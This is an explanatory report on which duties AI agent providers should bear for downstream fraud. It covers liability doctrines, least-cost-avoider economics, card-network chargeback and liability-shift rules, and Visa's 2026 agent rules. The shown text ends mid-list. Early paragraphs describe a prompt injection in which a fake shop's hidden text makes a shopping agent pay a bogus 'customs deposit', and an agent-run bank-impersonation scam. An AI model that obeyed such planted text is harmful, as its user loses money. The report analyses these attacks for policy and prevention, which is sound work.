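# What duties AI agent providers should bear for downstream fraud

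## Agent providers, kinds of fraud and kinds of duty

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, whereas a plain chatbot writes text and leaves the person to act on it. As of late 2026, consumer agents browse the web, send email and buy goods through accounts that their users connect to them. An agent provider is a company that runs such an agent for users. Some providers developed the underlying model themselves, while others rent it from another company. Downstream fraud is fraud committed by someone other than the provider, in which the provider's agent is used as a tool or channel or is itself deceived. Legislators and courts now have to decide what providers must do to prevent this fraud and when providers must pay for the losses.

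Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that agents increase the risk of harm because they remove a human check. When a model produced only text, a human had to read it and decide what to do with it, which limited the harm.

In outbound fraud, a user employs an agent to defraud other people. For example, a man might sign up under a false name and have his agent contact several hundred retirees, posing as their bank's security desk, to persuade them to move their savings to a "safe" account. The user won't stop the scheme, and each victim sees only one conversation. The provider has the instruction, the script and the contact list, and could stop the scheme before the agent sends the first message.

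In inbound fraud, someone deceives the agent or takes over its account, and its user loses money. For example, an honest customer asks her agent to order running shoes, and it lands on a fake shop whose page contains hidden instructions for any visiting agent to add a "customs deposit", which the agent pays. This is a prompt injection, text planted where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The provider might have prevented the loss by building an agent that ignores such text, but the bank that signed up the fake shop to take cards could arguably have prevented it more easily by checking whether the shop existed.

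Agent error involves no deceiver, so it isn't fraud. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The agent was able to make the purchase, but the user didn't want it. The user could have prevented it by setting a spending limit, and the provider could have prevented it by building in a request for confirmation. The user's bank had little chance of stopping the payment, because it looked like any other grocery order. Users will dispute such charges through the same procedures they use for fraud, so rules written for fraud will also affect agent error.

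### The chain behind an agent

Several companies stand between the person who types an instruction and the person who loses money, and each sees only part of what happens. Arrangements vary, but the usual division is as follows.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text passing through the model, if it hosts the model; often little about the end user | What the model refuses to do; which providers may use it |
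| Agent provider | The user's account and instructions; the pages, messages and purchases the agent handles | Who gets an agent; what the agent may do without asking; when it stops |
| Business deploying an agent | Its own customers and what the agent tells them | The agent's tasks and the offers it may make |
| User | The request, and later the bill | Spending limits, connected accounts, approvals |
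| Merchant | The order and delivery address; sometimes the fact that an agent is buying | Whether to accept the order, or agents at all |
| Bank | Payments in and out of its customers' accounts, without the conversation behind them | Whether to hold, refuse or reverse a payment |
| Phone carrier | Numbers, times and volume of calls, usually without the words | Whether to connect a call |

The provider can see more of an outbound fraud than anyone else in the chain, but only while the fraud is carried out through its agent. Investment scammers typically make contact on social media or by text, then quickly move the victim to a private messaging app, so a provider whose agent wrote the opening message may never see the request for money.

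Courts are already considering whether merchants can turn agents away. Perplexity's Comet agent logged in to users' Amazon accounts, at their direction, to browse and buy. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The dispute then went to the federal appeals court. In a June 2026 review of American law on agents, the law firm FKKS noted that blocking agents can help prevent fraud and can also protect a platform's advertising income.

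U.S. law has not settled who is liable for an AI agent's acts. FKKS expects courts to use existing doctrines (agency, product liability, negligence, contract), and early decisions have allowed claims against both businesses that use AI and vendors that supply it. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's incorrect statement to a customer about bereavement fares. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed against a vendor of hiring software, on the theory that the vendor acted as the employers' agent. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open how these companies divide liability among themselves. They will try to do so by contract, but a contract between a vendor and a business does not bind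 the consumer who lost the money.

### What the fraud figures count

Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses totaling $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion in 2024, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crime more broadly, counts $20.877 billion in losses from about a million complaints. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI's complaint center contributes to the FTC's database. Both totals are also far too low. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and it estimates that the true cost for 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

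The FTC testimony attributes no share of the losses to AI. The FBI links AI to 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of the reported total. Investment scams account for $632 million of that. The AI figure depends on victims noticing and reporting that AI was involved, and the FBI notes that many do not realize it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both that number and the $148 billion total are roughly seven times the corresponding FBI figures, so the estimate appears to correct for underreporting without adding separate evidence about AI.

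The FBI uses "AI" to mean fake profiles, machine-written chat, cloned voices and doctored video. It has no category for an agent that contacts victims or spends money by itself, so the official statistics offer no estimate of agent fraud. Of the $893 million in AI-related losses, about $659 million involved cryptocurrency, while credit card and check fraud accounted for under $2 million. A card payment can be reversed through a chargeback if the cardholder disputes it, but cryptocurrency has no equivalent. Refund rules limited to cards would have missed most of these losses.

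### Duties from light to heavy

A legislature could ask a provider for as little as a name on file or as much as full repayment of every victim. In rough order of weight, the options are these:

1. Identify customers. The provider checks who a user is before supplying an agent, as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules and as some AI companies already do for some users.
2. Label the agent. People and websites that deal with the agent learn that it is one, and perhaps on whose behalf it acts.
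3. Keep records. The provider stores what the user authorized and what the agent then did, so that an investigator can reconstruct a fraud.
4. Act on notice. When a victim, a bank or the police report an account, the provider investigates and, if the report holds up, cuts the account off.
5. Monitor. The provider looks for fraud on its own initiative.
6. Share losses. The provider pays part of what the victim lost, for instance when it had skipped a required safeguard.
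7. Reimburse in full.

The order is debatable in places. Scanning everyone's correspondence for signs of fraud may burden honest users more than paying a modest share of losses would burden a provider. Labeling has an old precedent. Riedl and Desai point out that the law governing human agents covers whether an outsider knows that the agent acts for a principal, so that the outsider can decide whether to deal with that person. They find that computer science has given this little attention.

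A liability rule must also specify when a provider has to pay. Strict liability makes it pay for the loss however careful it was. Negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Knowledge-based liability makes it pay only if it knew about the fraud, or had reason to know, and failed to act. The "reason to know" test overlaps with negligence, since a court will ask what a careful company would have noticed.

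American defamation law traditionally used most of this range. According to the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, telephone companies were not liable for what callers said, bookstores were liable if they knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory, and newspapers were strictly liable for what they printed. Responsibility rose with control over the content. An agent provider doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Its software may compose the fraudulent message, which a phone company never does, but it does so at the direction of a stranger whom no editor has vetted.

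Strict liability can reach intermediaries outside publishing, too. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery from a third-party seller because it was so heavily involved in the sale (reviewed by the law firm Buchalter, 2026). A negligence standard would be more lenient toward agent providers but less predictable. FKKS expects courts to examine how a company tested, monitored and maintained human oversight of its agent, and warns that conduct considered reasonable now may look negligent once industry practice matures.

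### Choosing who should bear them

The usual starting point in economics is Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*. Its central idea, as a Federalist Society lecture summarizes it, is that the party that can prevent or remedy a loss most cheaply should pay for it. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits the book with giving tort scholars the language they still argue in.

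In a hypothetical case, a fake shop is about to take $1,000 from agent users. The shop's bank could prevent this with a $20 check, the agent provider with $60 of extra filtering, and the users with $300 worth of their own time. If the bank is liable, it will spend $20 to avoid paying $1,000. Users would also prevent the fraud if they bore the loss, but at fifteen times the cost. If every available precaution cost more than $1,000, it would be cheaper to let the fraud happen and decide who bears the loss. In general, a party that spends *x* on care and leaves a probability *p(x)* of a loss *h* creates a total expected cost of *x + p(x)h*. Making that party liable for *h* gives it a reason to choose the *x* that minimizes this cost.

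In a chain of seven parties, nobody knows everyone else's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, analyze accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither party can tell which of them a court will later name as the least-cost avoider, both take too little care, since each one's precautions also reduce the other's exposure. Agent fraud has the same structure with more parties, which is a reason to assign duties by rule beforehand rather than leave courts to identify the least-cost avoider after each loss.

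In one sense the fraudster is always the cheapest avoider, since he could simply not commit the fraud. But fraud pays whenever the gain exceeds *q × s*, where *q* is the chance of being caught and *s* is what a court can then take. *q* is close to zero for a gang abroad, and *s* is close to zero for someone who has already spent the money. Economists call such people judgment-proof, and Spier (2023) lists this problem as a standard rationale for extending liability to third parties. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) analyzes the problem for a platform that connects firms with users. If harmful firms can pay in full for the damage they do, making the platform liable adds nothing. If they cannot, making the platform liable for the remainder gives it a reason to raise its prices and to invest in finding and blocking those firms.

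American enforcement already follows this logic. The FTC told Congress that the threat of civil penalties does not always dissuade people willing to commit crimes, and that cases abroad are slow and expensive to bring, so it has prioritized pursuing American companies that unlawfully help foreign scammers. *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010) reports the same rationale for enlisting payment companies, which is that intermediaries can find online wrongdoers whom governments can't easily find.

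Being reachable is not enough to justify making an intermediary pay. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that mandatory platform liability can leave consumers better or worse off. It is less likely to help when sellers are judgment-proof, which is where the argument for it seemed strongest, though the gains improve if the platform responds by investing in screening. Both models concern marketplaces rather than agents, but they give reason to ask whether a liable provider could tell fraudsters from customers, since liability would mostly act as a tax if it could not.

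Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, turned this question into a test. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He thought it justified under four conditions, quoted in Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006): (1) the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it; (2) private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak; (3) the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have; and (4) legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

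Outbound fraud easily meets the condition on incentives, because the victims are strangers to the provider while the fraudster is a paying subscriber. With inbound fraud, the provider's own customers lose money and may leave, so the provider already has some market incentive to prevent it. Agent error involves no wrongdoer to shut out, so it does not raise a gatekeeping question, and the ordinary law on products and services that fail seems to fit it better.

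The case against outbound fraudsters is weakest on the condition about alternatives. Riedl and Desai note that malicious users can obtain models without safety training and run them on their own machines, if they have the hardware and the skill. A duty on providers would push the more capable fraudsters to do this. They would still need a bank account or a phone line, so banks and carriers would keep some leverage over them.

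Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. An agent provider would act as a bouncer if it checked identities and as a chaperone if it monitored use. It is better placed to be a chaperone than most online companies because it handles the task from the first instruction onward.

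Kraakman also counted the burden that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties, and the main objection to liability starts with that burden. An intermediary that must pay for fraud bears the whole loss when a customer turns out to be a criminal, but collects only a small part of the value when the customer is honest. Zittrain cites Assaf Hamdani's 2002 argument that strict liability for online gatekeepers would therefore deter too much. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made the same point about speech, arguing that the threat of liability makes companies less willing to host users' material and leads them to block lawful content (CDT 2012).

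Suppose a provider earns $5 a month from each new customer with no credit history. One in a thousand of these customers is a fraudster who uses the agent to take $10,000 a month from victims, so the expected loss is $10 a month per account. The agent is worth $30 a month to each honest user, so society gains if the provider serves the group. But a provider that must reimburse victims in full loses an average of $5 a month per account, and if it can't identify the fraudster, it will refuse the 999 honest customers too.

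The provider could instead raise the price by $5 or more, as Hua and Spier's model predicts, and most of these users would presumably pay. That works less well if the service is free or the provider charges everyone the same. Losses could also be shared. A provider that bears 40 percent of losses expects to pay $4 per account and keeps these users, but it will spend no more than 40 cents to prevent a dollar of fraud. Under a negligence rule, a careful provider owes nothing and has no reason to turn these users away, provided that courts can define careful conduct for a product this new.

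## Card networks: how loss rules made banks and merchants prevent fraud

The card industry settles fraud liability by rule instead of leaving it to courts. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects issuers, the banks that give cards to consumers, with acquirers, the banks that sign up merchants. Both must accept the network's rules to take part, so they know in advance who will bear the loss from most kinds of fraudulent payment. Whoever expects to bear it can then work out how much to spend on prevention.

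### One disputed payment

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to buy $200 headphones from an honest online shop. The shop sends the card details through its acquirer and the network to the issuer, which approves the payment, and the shop ships the headphones. The issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer pays the shop, minus fees. The issuer now expects the cardholder to repay it, and the shop doesn't know that the card number was stolen.

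When the cardholder disputes the charge, the issuer takes it off her bill and files a chargeback, which recovers the $200 from the acquirer through the network. The acquirer then debits the shop, which has lost both the headphones and the money and often owes a fee as well. If the shop has closed or emptied its account, the acquirer keeps the loss. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) notes that the cost of a fraudulent payment can fall on the cardholder, her bank, the merchant or the merchant's bank.

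The shop can contest the chargeback, for instance by showing that the customer placed earlier orders from the same device without disputing them. If the two banks still disagree, the network arbitrates. According to *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)*, a guide from Chargeflow, which handles chargebacks for merchants, a Visa cardholder usually has 120 days to file, each response stage allows 30 days, and a bank has 10 days to request arbitration. A $200 sale can therefore stay in doubt for months.

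A debit cardholder starts in a weaker position because the money leaves her account immediately. Her bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime, though it may hold back up to $50, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* explains. If the bank decides there was no error, it can take the credit back.

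### What a cardholder can lose

The federal Truth in Lending Act, which Regulation Z implements, limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50 (FDIC, 2012). The U.S. Code also requires the issuer to prove that the conditions for charging the cardholder even that much have been met.

Regulation E, which covers debit cards, limits how much a cardholder can lose to fraud, and the limit rises if she delays reporting it, according to a February 2025 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Say a thief steals a debit card and spends $900. If the cardholder tells her bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after receiving a statement that shows it, there is no limit on her liability for anything the thief takes after that. These tiers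 give her a reason to call the bank promptly, the one precaution that takes almost no effort.

Both laws protect people against payments they did not authorize. They offer much less protection if a scammer persuades someone to send a bank transfer. It is also open to dispute how they apply to purchases made by an agent.

The networks promise more than the law requires. Visa advertises zero liability for unauthorized transactions, and its rulebook includes zero liability among the core rules on issuing cards (Visa, 2024). Networks and issuers collect fees when people use their cards, so they benefit when people feel safe using them.

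Cardholders nevertheless bear more than this promise suggests. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* report on 2023 found that cardholders absorbed 21.8 percent of fraud losses on debit cards from banks with more than $10 billion in assets, up from less than 1.8 percent in 2011. Prepaid cards explain part of the increase. Fraud takes about 3 percent of the money spent with them, and cardholders bear over half of that. But the cardholders' share also rose across every type of fraud. The Kansas City Fed found no change in the law or in network rules between 2011 and 2021 that would explain the rise. Cardholders may have become slower to report fraud, or banks may have become stricter about refunds, but nobody has established which.

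### Moving the loss to whoever skipped the safeguard

Until October 2015, the issuer generally bore the loss when someone paid in an American shop with a counterfeit card. Counterfeiting was easy because a card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal could copy the data and reuse it. A chip produces a new code for each payment, but it helps only if the issuer has put it in the card and the merchant has a terminal that can read it. Neither wanted to pay for an upgrade that depended on the other also upgrading.

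In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from October 1, 2015, a merchant without a chip terminal would bear the loss from fraud on a chip card. If both the merchant and the issuer had upgraded to chips, or neither had, the issuer would still bear the loss. Gas stations had until October 2020 to upgrade.

Online payments follow a different rule because a shop can't read a card's chip online. The merchant generally bears the loss from fraud, but can shift it to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, which has the issuer check the buyer's identity with a one-time password, a PIN or a fingerprint before the payment goes through.

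| Payment | Safeguard | Who usually bears a fraud loss |
|---|---|---|
| In a shop | Chip in the card, no chip terminal | Merchant |
| In a shop | Both sides have chip technology, or neither does | Issuer |
| Online | No 3-D Secure check | Merchant |
| Online | Buyer passed a 3-D Secure check | Issuer |

The chip rule penalizes a merchant for lacking the safeguard. Under 3-D Secure, the issuer that carried out the check bears the loss, so it has a reason to check properly. In both cases the parties know beforehand who will pay, which removes the uncertainty that weakens care in Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model.

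American merchants responded to the chip rule. Excluding prepaid cards, chip payments rose from less than 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022. Governments in many other countries had pushed for or ordered the switch to chips, while in the United States the industry managed it mostly through contract terms.

Far fewer merchants took up 3-D Secure. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, reports that merchants in Australia, Britain and the European Union use it widely, while adoption in the United States is narrow. On the debit networks of Visa, Mastercard and Discover, merchants' losses from online fraud rose from 10 basis points of online spending (10 cents per $100) in 2011 to 15 in 2019, then fell to 13.4 in 2021. Issuers' losses stayed at around 4 basis points. Many merchants were evidently bearing losses they could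 have passed to issuers, presumably because they expected the extra step at checkout to cost them more in lost sales.

### What happened to fraud

In the first full year of the chip rule, card fraud fell in shops but rose in remote payments. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study found that counterfeit card fraud fell 14 percent, from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, and all in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion. Remote fraud (mostly online) grew from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose, although it barely changed as a share of spending, from 13.55 to 13.46 basis points.

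Visa (2019) reported a larger effect over a longer period. Counterfeit fraud was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at merchants that had completed the upgrade, and 62 percent lower across all US merchants. The 62 percent figure is the better guide to the rule's effect, since criminals could take counterfeit cards to shops that still relied on the stripe.

The Kansas City Fed's debit figures are less encouraging, and they extend two years later. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 by 2021. On the smaller networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, it rose at first and then fell to 1.7. The rate in Australia and France was around 0.1. The Fed's estimates use data from large issuers and assume how much of their customers' spending was in person, while Visa's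 figures include credit cards, so the two need not match. Both are consistent with a fall in fraud followed by a rebound.

Criminals got around the chip by copying magnetic stripes with hidden readers on fuel pumps and cash machines, then making cards with deliberately damaged chips so that terminals fell back on the stripe. The Kansas City Fed thinks this may explain part of the rebound. Fraud with lost or stolen cards also nearly tripled on the large networks, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. A chip doesn't verify who is holding the card. Many other countries paired it with a PIN, but the large American networks paired it with a signature, then dropped the signature in 2018. The liability shift got merchants to install chip readers but gave them little reason to add other safeguards such as PINs.

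How much fraud moved online is harder to establish. Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion in 2016, more than fraud in shops fell, but the Federal Reserve cautioned against inferring much from two years of data. Hayashi looked at fraud rates instead of dollars and found no surge after the chip rule. The online debit fraud rate on the large networks rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before the rule could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 over the following two. Online debit spending on these networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so dollar losses would have grown a great deal even at a constant fraud rate.

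Other countries did see online fraud jump when they introduced chip cards. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because fraud in shops remained fairly easy, and that American online merchants already had decent defenses by 2015. On this evidence, displacement probably accounts for some, but not most, of the growth in online fraud.

The system as a whole has not reduced the rate of fraud. Fraud losses on debit cards from large issuers rose from 7.8 basis points of spending in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, and online fraud made up more than half of the 2023 total. The rules did keep losses under 0.2 percent of spending while a large part of shopping moved online, where nobody can inspect the card or the buyer.

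### Policing merchants through their banks

Visa can't investigate every shop that takes its cards, so it makes acquirers responsible for them. In a guide for acquirers, Visa (2024) says they are liable for their merchants' actions and, under the network's rules, responsible for any losses their merchants incur. An acquirer must have written policies for vetting merchants before it signs them up and for monitoring them afterwards. In Kraakman's terms, it acts as a bouncer when it vets merchants and as a chaperone when it monitors them. It must also have a contract with each merchant that requires the merchant to follow Visa's rules, forbids the merchant to submit payments it knows to be fraudulent, and recognizes Visa's right to cut the merchant off.

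Visa then checks the results. Its monitoring program calculates a ratio each month for payments made without the card present:

*(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments*

The merchant limit was 2.2 percent when the current program began in 2025. It fell to 1.5 percent on April 1, 2026 in Asia-Pacific, Canada, the European Union and the United States (Visa, 2025). The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. One fraudulent payment can count twice if the issuer reports it as fraud and the cardholder disputes it.

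A shop with 100,000 online payments, 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes in a month has a ratio of 1.6 percent, which is over the limit. After a grace period for a first breach, the fee is $8 for each report or dispute, or $12,800 for that month, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment processor Checkout.com. *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, a guide by another processor, TabaPay, says Visa bills the acquirer, which may pass the charge on to the merchant.

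Acquirers face a tighter limit than merchants. Visa flags an acquirer as "above standard" when the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5 percent, and as "excessive" at 0.7 percent. An acquirer whose merchants all sat just under 1.5 percent would be far over its own limit, so it has reason to press a merchant, or drop it, well before Visa would act against the merchant itself. This matters most for small shops, which may never reach 1,500 cases but still count toward their acquirer's ratio.

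### What honest customers and merchants pay

The harm these fraud controls do to honest people is poorly measured. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study counts only payments that cleared and settled, so it omits genuine purchases that banks wrongly declined and orders that customers abandoned when the password text didn't arrive.

An issuer that bears fraud losses has a stronger incentive than a merchant to decline risky payments, including many honest ones. In 2023 the average debit purchase made without the card present was about $64, and a large issuer earned an average fee of 22 cents on a payment over one of the main networks. The issuer therefore risks $64 to earn 22 cents. Looking only at that payment, it should refuse anything with more than about a 1 in 290 chance of fraud, although nearly all the customers it turned away would be honest. A merchant with a 10 percent margin earns $6.40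 on the same sale and risks goods worth $57.60, so it would accept up to a 1 in 10 chance of fraud.

Real issuers are more lenient than this, because a customer whose card keeps getting declined will switch to another. Still, the example puts numbers on Hamdani's argument that strict liability deters too much. The rate of false positives depends on who pays for fraud and on how good the screening is. If the party that pays earns very little on each payment, it will turn away more honest people.

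The loss rules also have a cost in false disputes, where some cardholders dispute purchases they made, either because they don't recognize the charge or because they want the goods for free. Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019 (Visa 2026). That total doesn't separate false disputes from genuine ones, and Visa published it while announcing new tools for handling disputes. The increase is also only about 5 percent a year, close to the recent growth in the number of US debit payments, so it is weak evidence that cardholders have become less honest.

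A single false dispute can still hurt a small business. When Visa changed its dispute rules in 2023 to let merchants use more evidence, it quoted a business owner who said that losing a dispute meant losing the membership fee and paying a penalty, which could decide whether the business made payroll. Visa's monitoring ratio leaves out disputes that the merchant settles early through approved channels, but Visa's fact sheet lists no exemption for disputes that the merchant fights and wins. A merchant near the ratio's limit may therefore find it cheaper to refund a customer it believes is lying.

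Banks can't easily tell a false claim from a true one. If an issuer asks for more proof before it refunds a charge, it will stop some dishonest cardholders but also refuse some real fraud victims. That may be one reason cardholders' share of debit losses has risen, though the data can't confirm it.

The harshest penalty for a merchant is being terminated for cause by its acquirer, because the merchant then goes on a shared list that other acquirers can check. The list stops fraudulent merchants from repeatedly switching acquirers. But if an acquirer lists an honest merchant by mistake, every other acquirer may refuse it too, and a business that sells online can hardly survive without cards.

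### Why the rules held together

Everyone involved in a card payment, except the thief, is bound by contract. The issuer and the acquirer have each agreed to the network's rules, the merchant has agreed to them through its acquirer, and the cardholder has an agreement with the issuer. The network can therefore change who pays for a given kind of fraud from a date it announces, as it did with chip cards, and can collect without going to court. It can enforce its rules by threatening exclusion, since few banks or merchants can afford to leave.

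The networks can also trace each loss to a particular payment. They record which issuer approved it, which merchant took it, whether the terminal read a chip, and whether the buyer passed a 3-D Secure check. Without those records, nobody could apply a liability shift, and Visa could not calculate a ratio for each merchant. Such records would be much less useful against a fraud that spans phone calls, messages and several accounts, where it may be unclear which company's service caused the loss.

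Finally, merchants pay issuers an interchange fee on every payment, which helps to fund fraud prevention. These fees came to $34.12 billion on US debit and prepaid cards in 2023. For large issuers, Regulation II caps the fee at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the purchase, with an extra cent for issuers that meet fraud-prevention standards. With that extra cent, the cap on a $64 purchase is about 25 cents. The Federal Reserve based the 5 basis points on issuers' fraud losses (Federal Register, *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing*, 2023). Because the same cap applies to every large issuer, an issuer that cuts its fraud losses keeps the savings.

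The extra cent rarely covers the full cost of prevention. In 2023 nearly 90 percent of the payments subject to the cap came from issuers that spent more than a cent per payment on prevention. They could afford to because, for almost all of those payments, the whole fee exceeded the issuer's combined costs of processing, fraud and prevention. A company that sells an AI agent for a flat monthly subscription collects nothing extra when the agent makes a risky payment, so it would have to fund prevention from another source.

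## Card-network rules for agents that buy

Card networks can use their rulebooks to set rules on who bears losses from AI agents' purchases, without waiting for a court or a legislature. In 2024 Visa's rulebook had requirements for digital wallets, marketplaces and payment facilitators but none for AI agents. Visa added requirements for agents in April 2026. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that such private rules and related technical standards will determine how banks classify and settle agent purchases long before courts resolve the legal questions.

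### A buyer who isn't there

Card networks classify payments by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the buyer takes part and can prove who she is. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription charge, the merchant uses a stored card with permission the buyer gave earlier. Mastercard requires each such charge to carry a code from the original payment, to show the issuer that the buyer once proved her identity. Visa uses a similar code.

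Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a certain camera once the price falls to $600. Eleven days later, the agent finds one at a shop she has never visited. She isn't there to prove her identity, and the shop has no earlier payment from her to link the purchase to, so it fits neither category.

The issuer's identity check, 3-D Secure, has the same problem. It examines up to 150 details of the buyer's device and behavior and lets most low-risk buyers through without further input. An agent running in a data center has an unusual internet address and doesn't type or touch a screen. As FBT Gibbons explains, the issuer's system then requires a one-time password, which the agent can't receive because it has no phone. Some companies get around this by using an exemption meant for corporate purchasing or a procedure for later payments linked to an earlier check. Neither was designed for consumer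 shopping, and issuers differ in how readily they approve such payments.

These failures affect who pays for fraud. An online merchant can generally shift a fraud loss to the issuer only if the buyer passes the 3-D Secure check. When an agent making a legitimate purchase fails the check, the merchant must either lose the sale or accept the order and bear the loss if it proves fraudulent.

### What Visa requires

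Visa released its agent framework on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Visa renumbered the rules in its October edition. The rules apply to "Agentic Payment Providers", companies whose agents pay on a cardholder's behalf.

A provider must register, obtain the cardholder's consent and verify her identity. It must also pay with a token, a substitute card number that Visa supplies for the purpose. These steps make it harder for a thief to load a stolen card into an agent. If a thief succeeded anyway, the real cardholder would not have consented, so the usual protection against unauthorized payments should apply.

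The cardholder then gives payment instructions, which must expire, and the provider may make only the purchases they allow. For the camera, she might specify the model, a limit of $600 and a deadline at the end of the month.

The provider must keep the order confirmation for 120 days after a purchase. This period is rather short, because a Visa cardholder usually has the same 120 days to file a dispute. If the cardholder disputes the charge on day 115 and the merchant takes most of its 30 days to respond, the provider may have deleted the confirmation before anyone asks for it.

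Visa can disqualify a provider that breaks the rules, which gives the provider a strong reason to comply but doesn't refund the user. The same rules make the cardholder responsible for what the provider does, as if she had made the purchase herself, according to *the chargeback form has no box for this*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells software for web agents. A cardholder who denies making an agent purchase has to dispute it under the same category as any other online payment.

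This resembles the ordinary law of agency, which binds a person to what her agent does within the authority she gave. It is harder to defend when the agent exceeds that authority, because the user has set a limit, as Visa's rules intend, and the provider has ignored it.

### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard's public processing rules, by contrast, don't mention agents. The company handles them through product programs such as Agent Pay, which has its own tokens and a framework for merchants. According to FBT Gibbons, a bank settling a dispute over an agent's Mastercard purchase must therefore infer the answer from rules on stored cards, identity checks and disputes, all written for human buyers. Two banks could reasonably reach different answers.

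American Express went furthest toward protecting users when it promised in April 2026 to protect cardholders against mistakes made by registered agents. It issues many of its own cards and signs up many of its own merchants, so it often bears losses that two separate banks would argue over on Visa's network. If it pays for agents' mistakes, it has a reason to register agents carefully and remove those that make too many mistakes.

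This promise doesn't cover users whose agents aren't registered. Few people could have relied on it at first, because the company's first integration of this kind, according to its head of innovation, was ChatGPT Wallet, which launched seven months later.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay with a user's card, and it began with American subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

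1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent fills a basket and shows her the items, the total and the card it proposes to use.
3. She approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what she allowed.
4. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge appears on her real card.

Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number, so a fake shop can't sell it or use it elsewhere. The approval step also prevents an agent from adding a $600 deposit to an order for shoes, provided the user reads the total, but it does little to help her judge whether the shop is real. She may also know less about the shop than if she had done the searching herself.

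ChatGPT Wallet doesn't insure purchases, but OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. The company's example is a defective item, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The shop decides on returns. The wallet has its own terms in addition to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which make users responsible for transactions that agents make on their behalf and require them to monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider.

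OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases for now, so a $600 sale brings it no fee from which to cover a loss.

The fingerprint check may not last in its present form. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely to agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The record would then show that the user allowed up to $600 on electronics in November, but no longer that she had seen this camera at this price.

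### What a signed mandate can prove

A mandate is a record of what a user allowed an agent to do. Several companies have designed mandates and related credentials that carry a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which stops matching if anyone alters the text. FBT Gibbons describes three systems:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses an intent mandate, which records what the user wants, and a cart mandate, which records the particular purchase.
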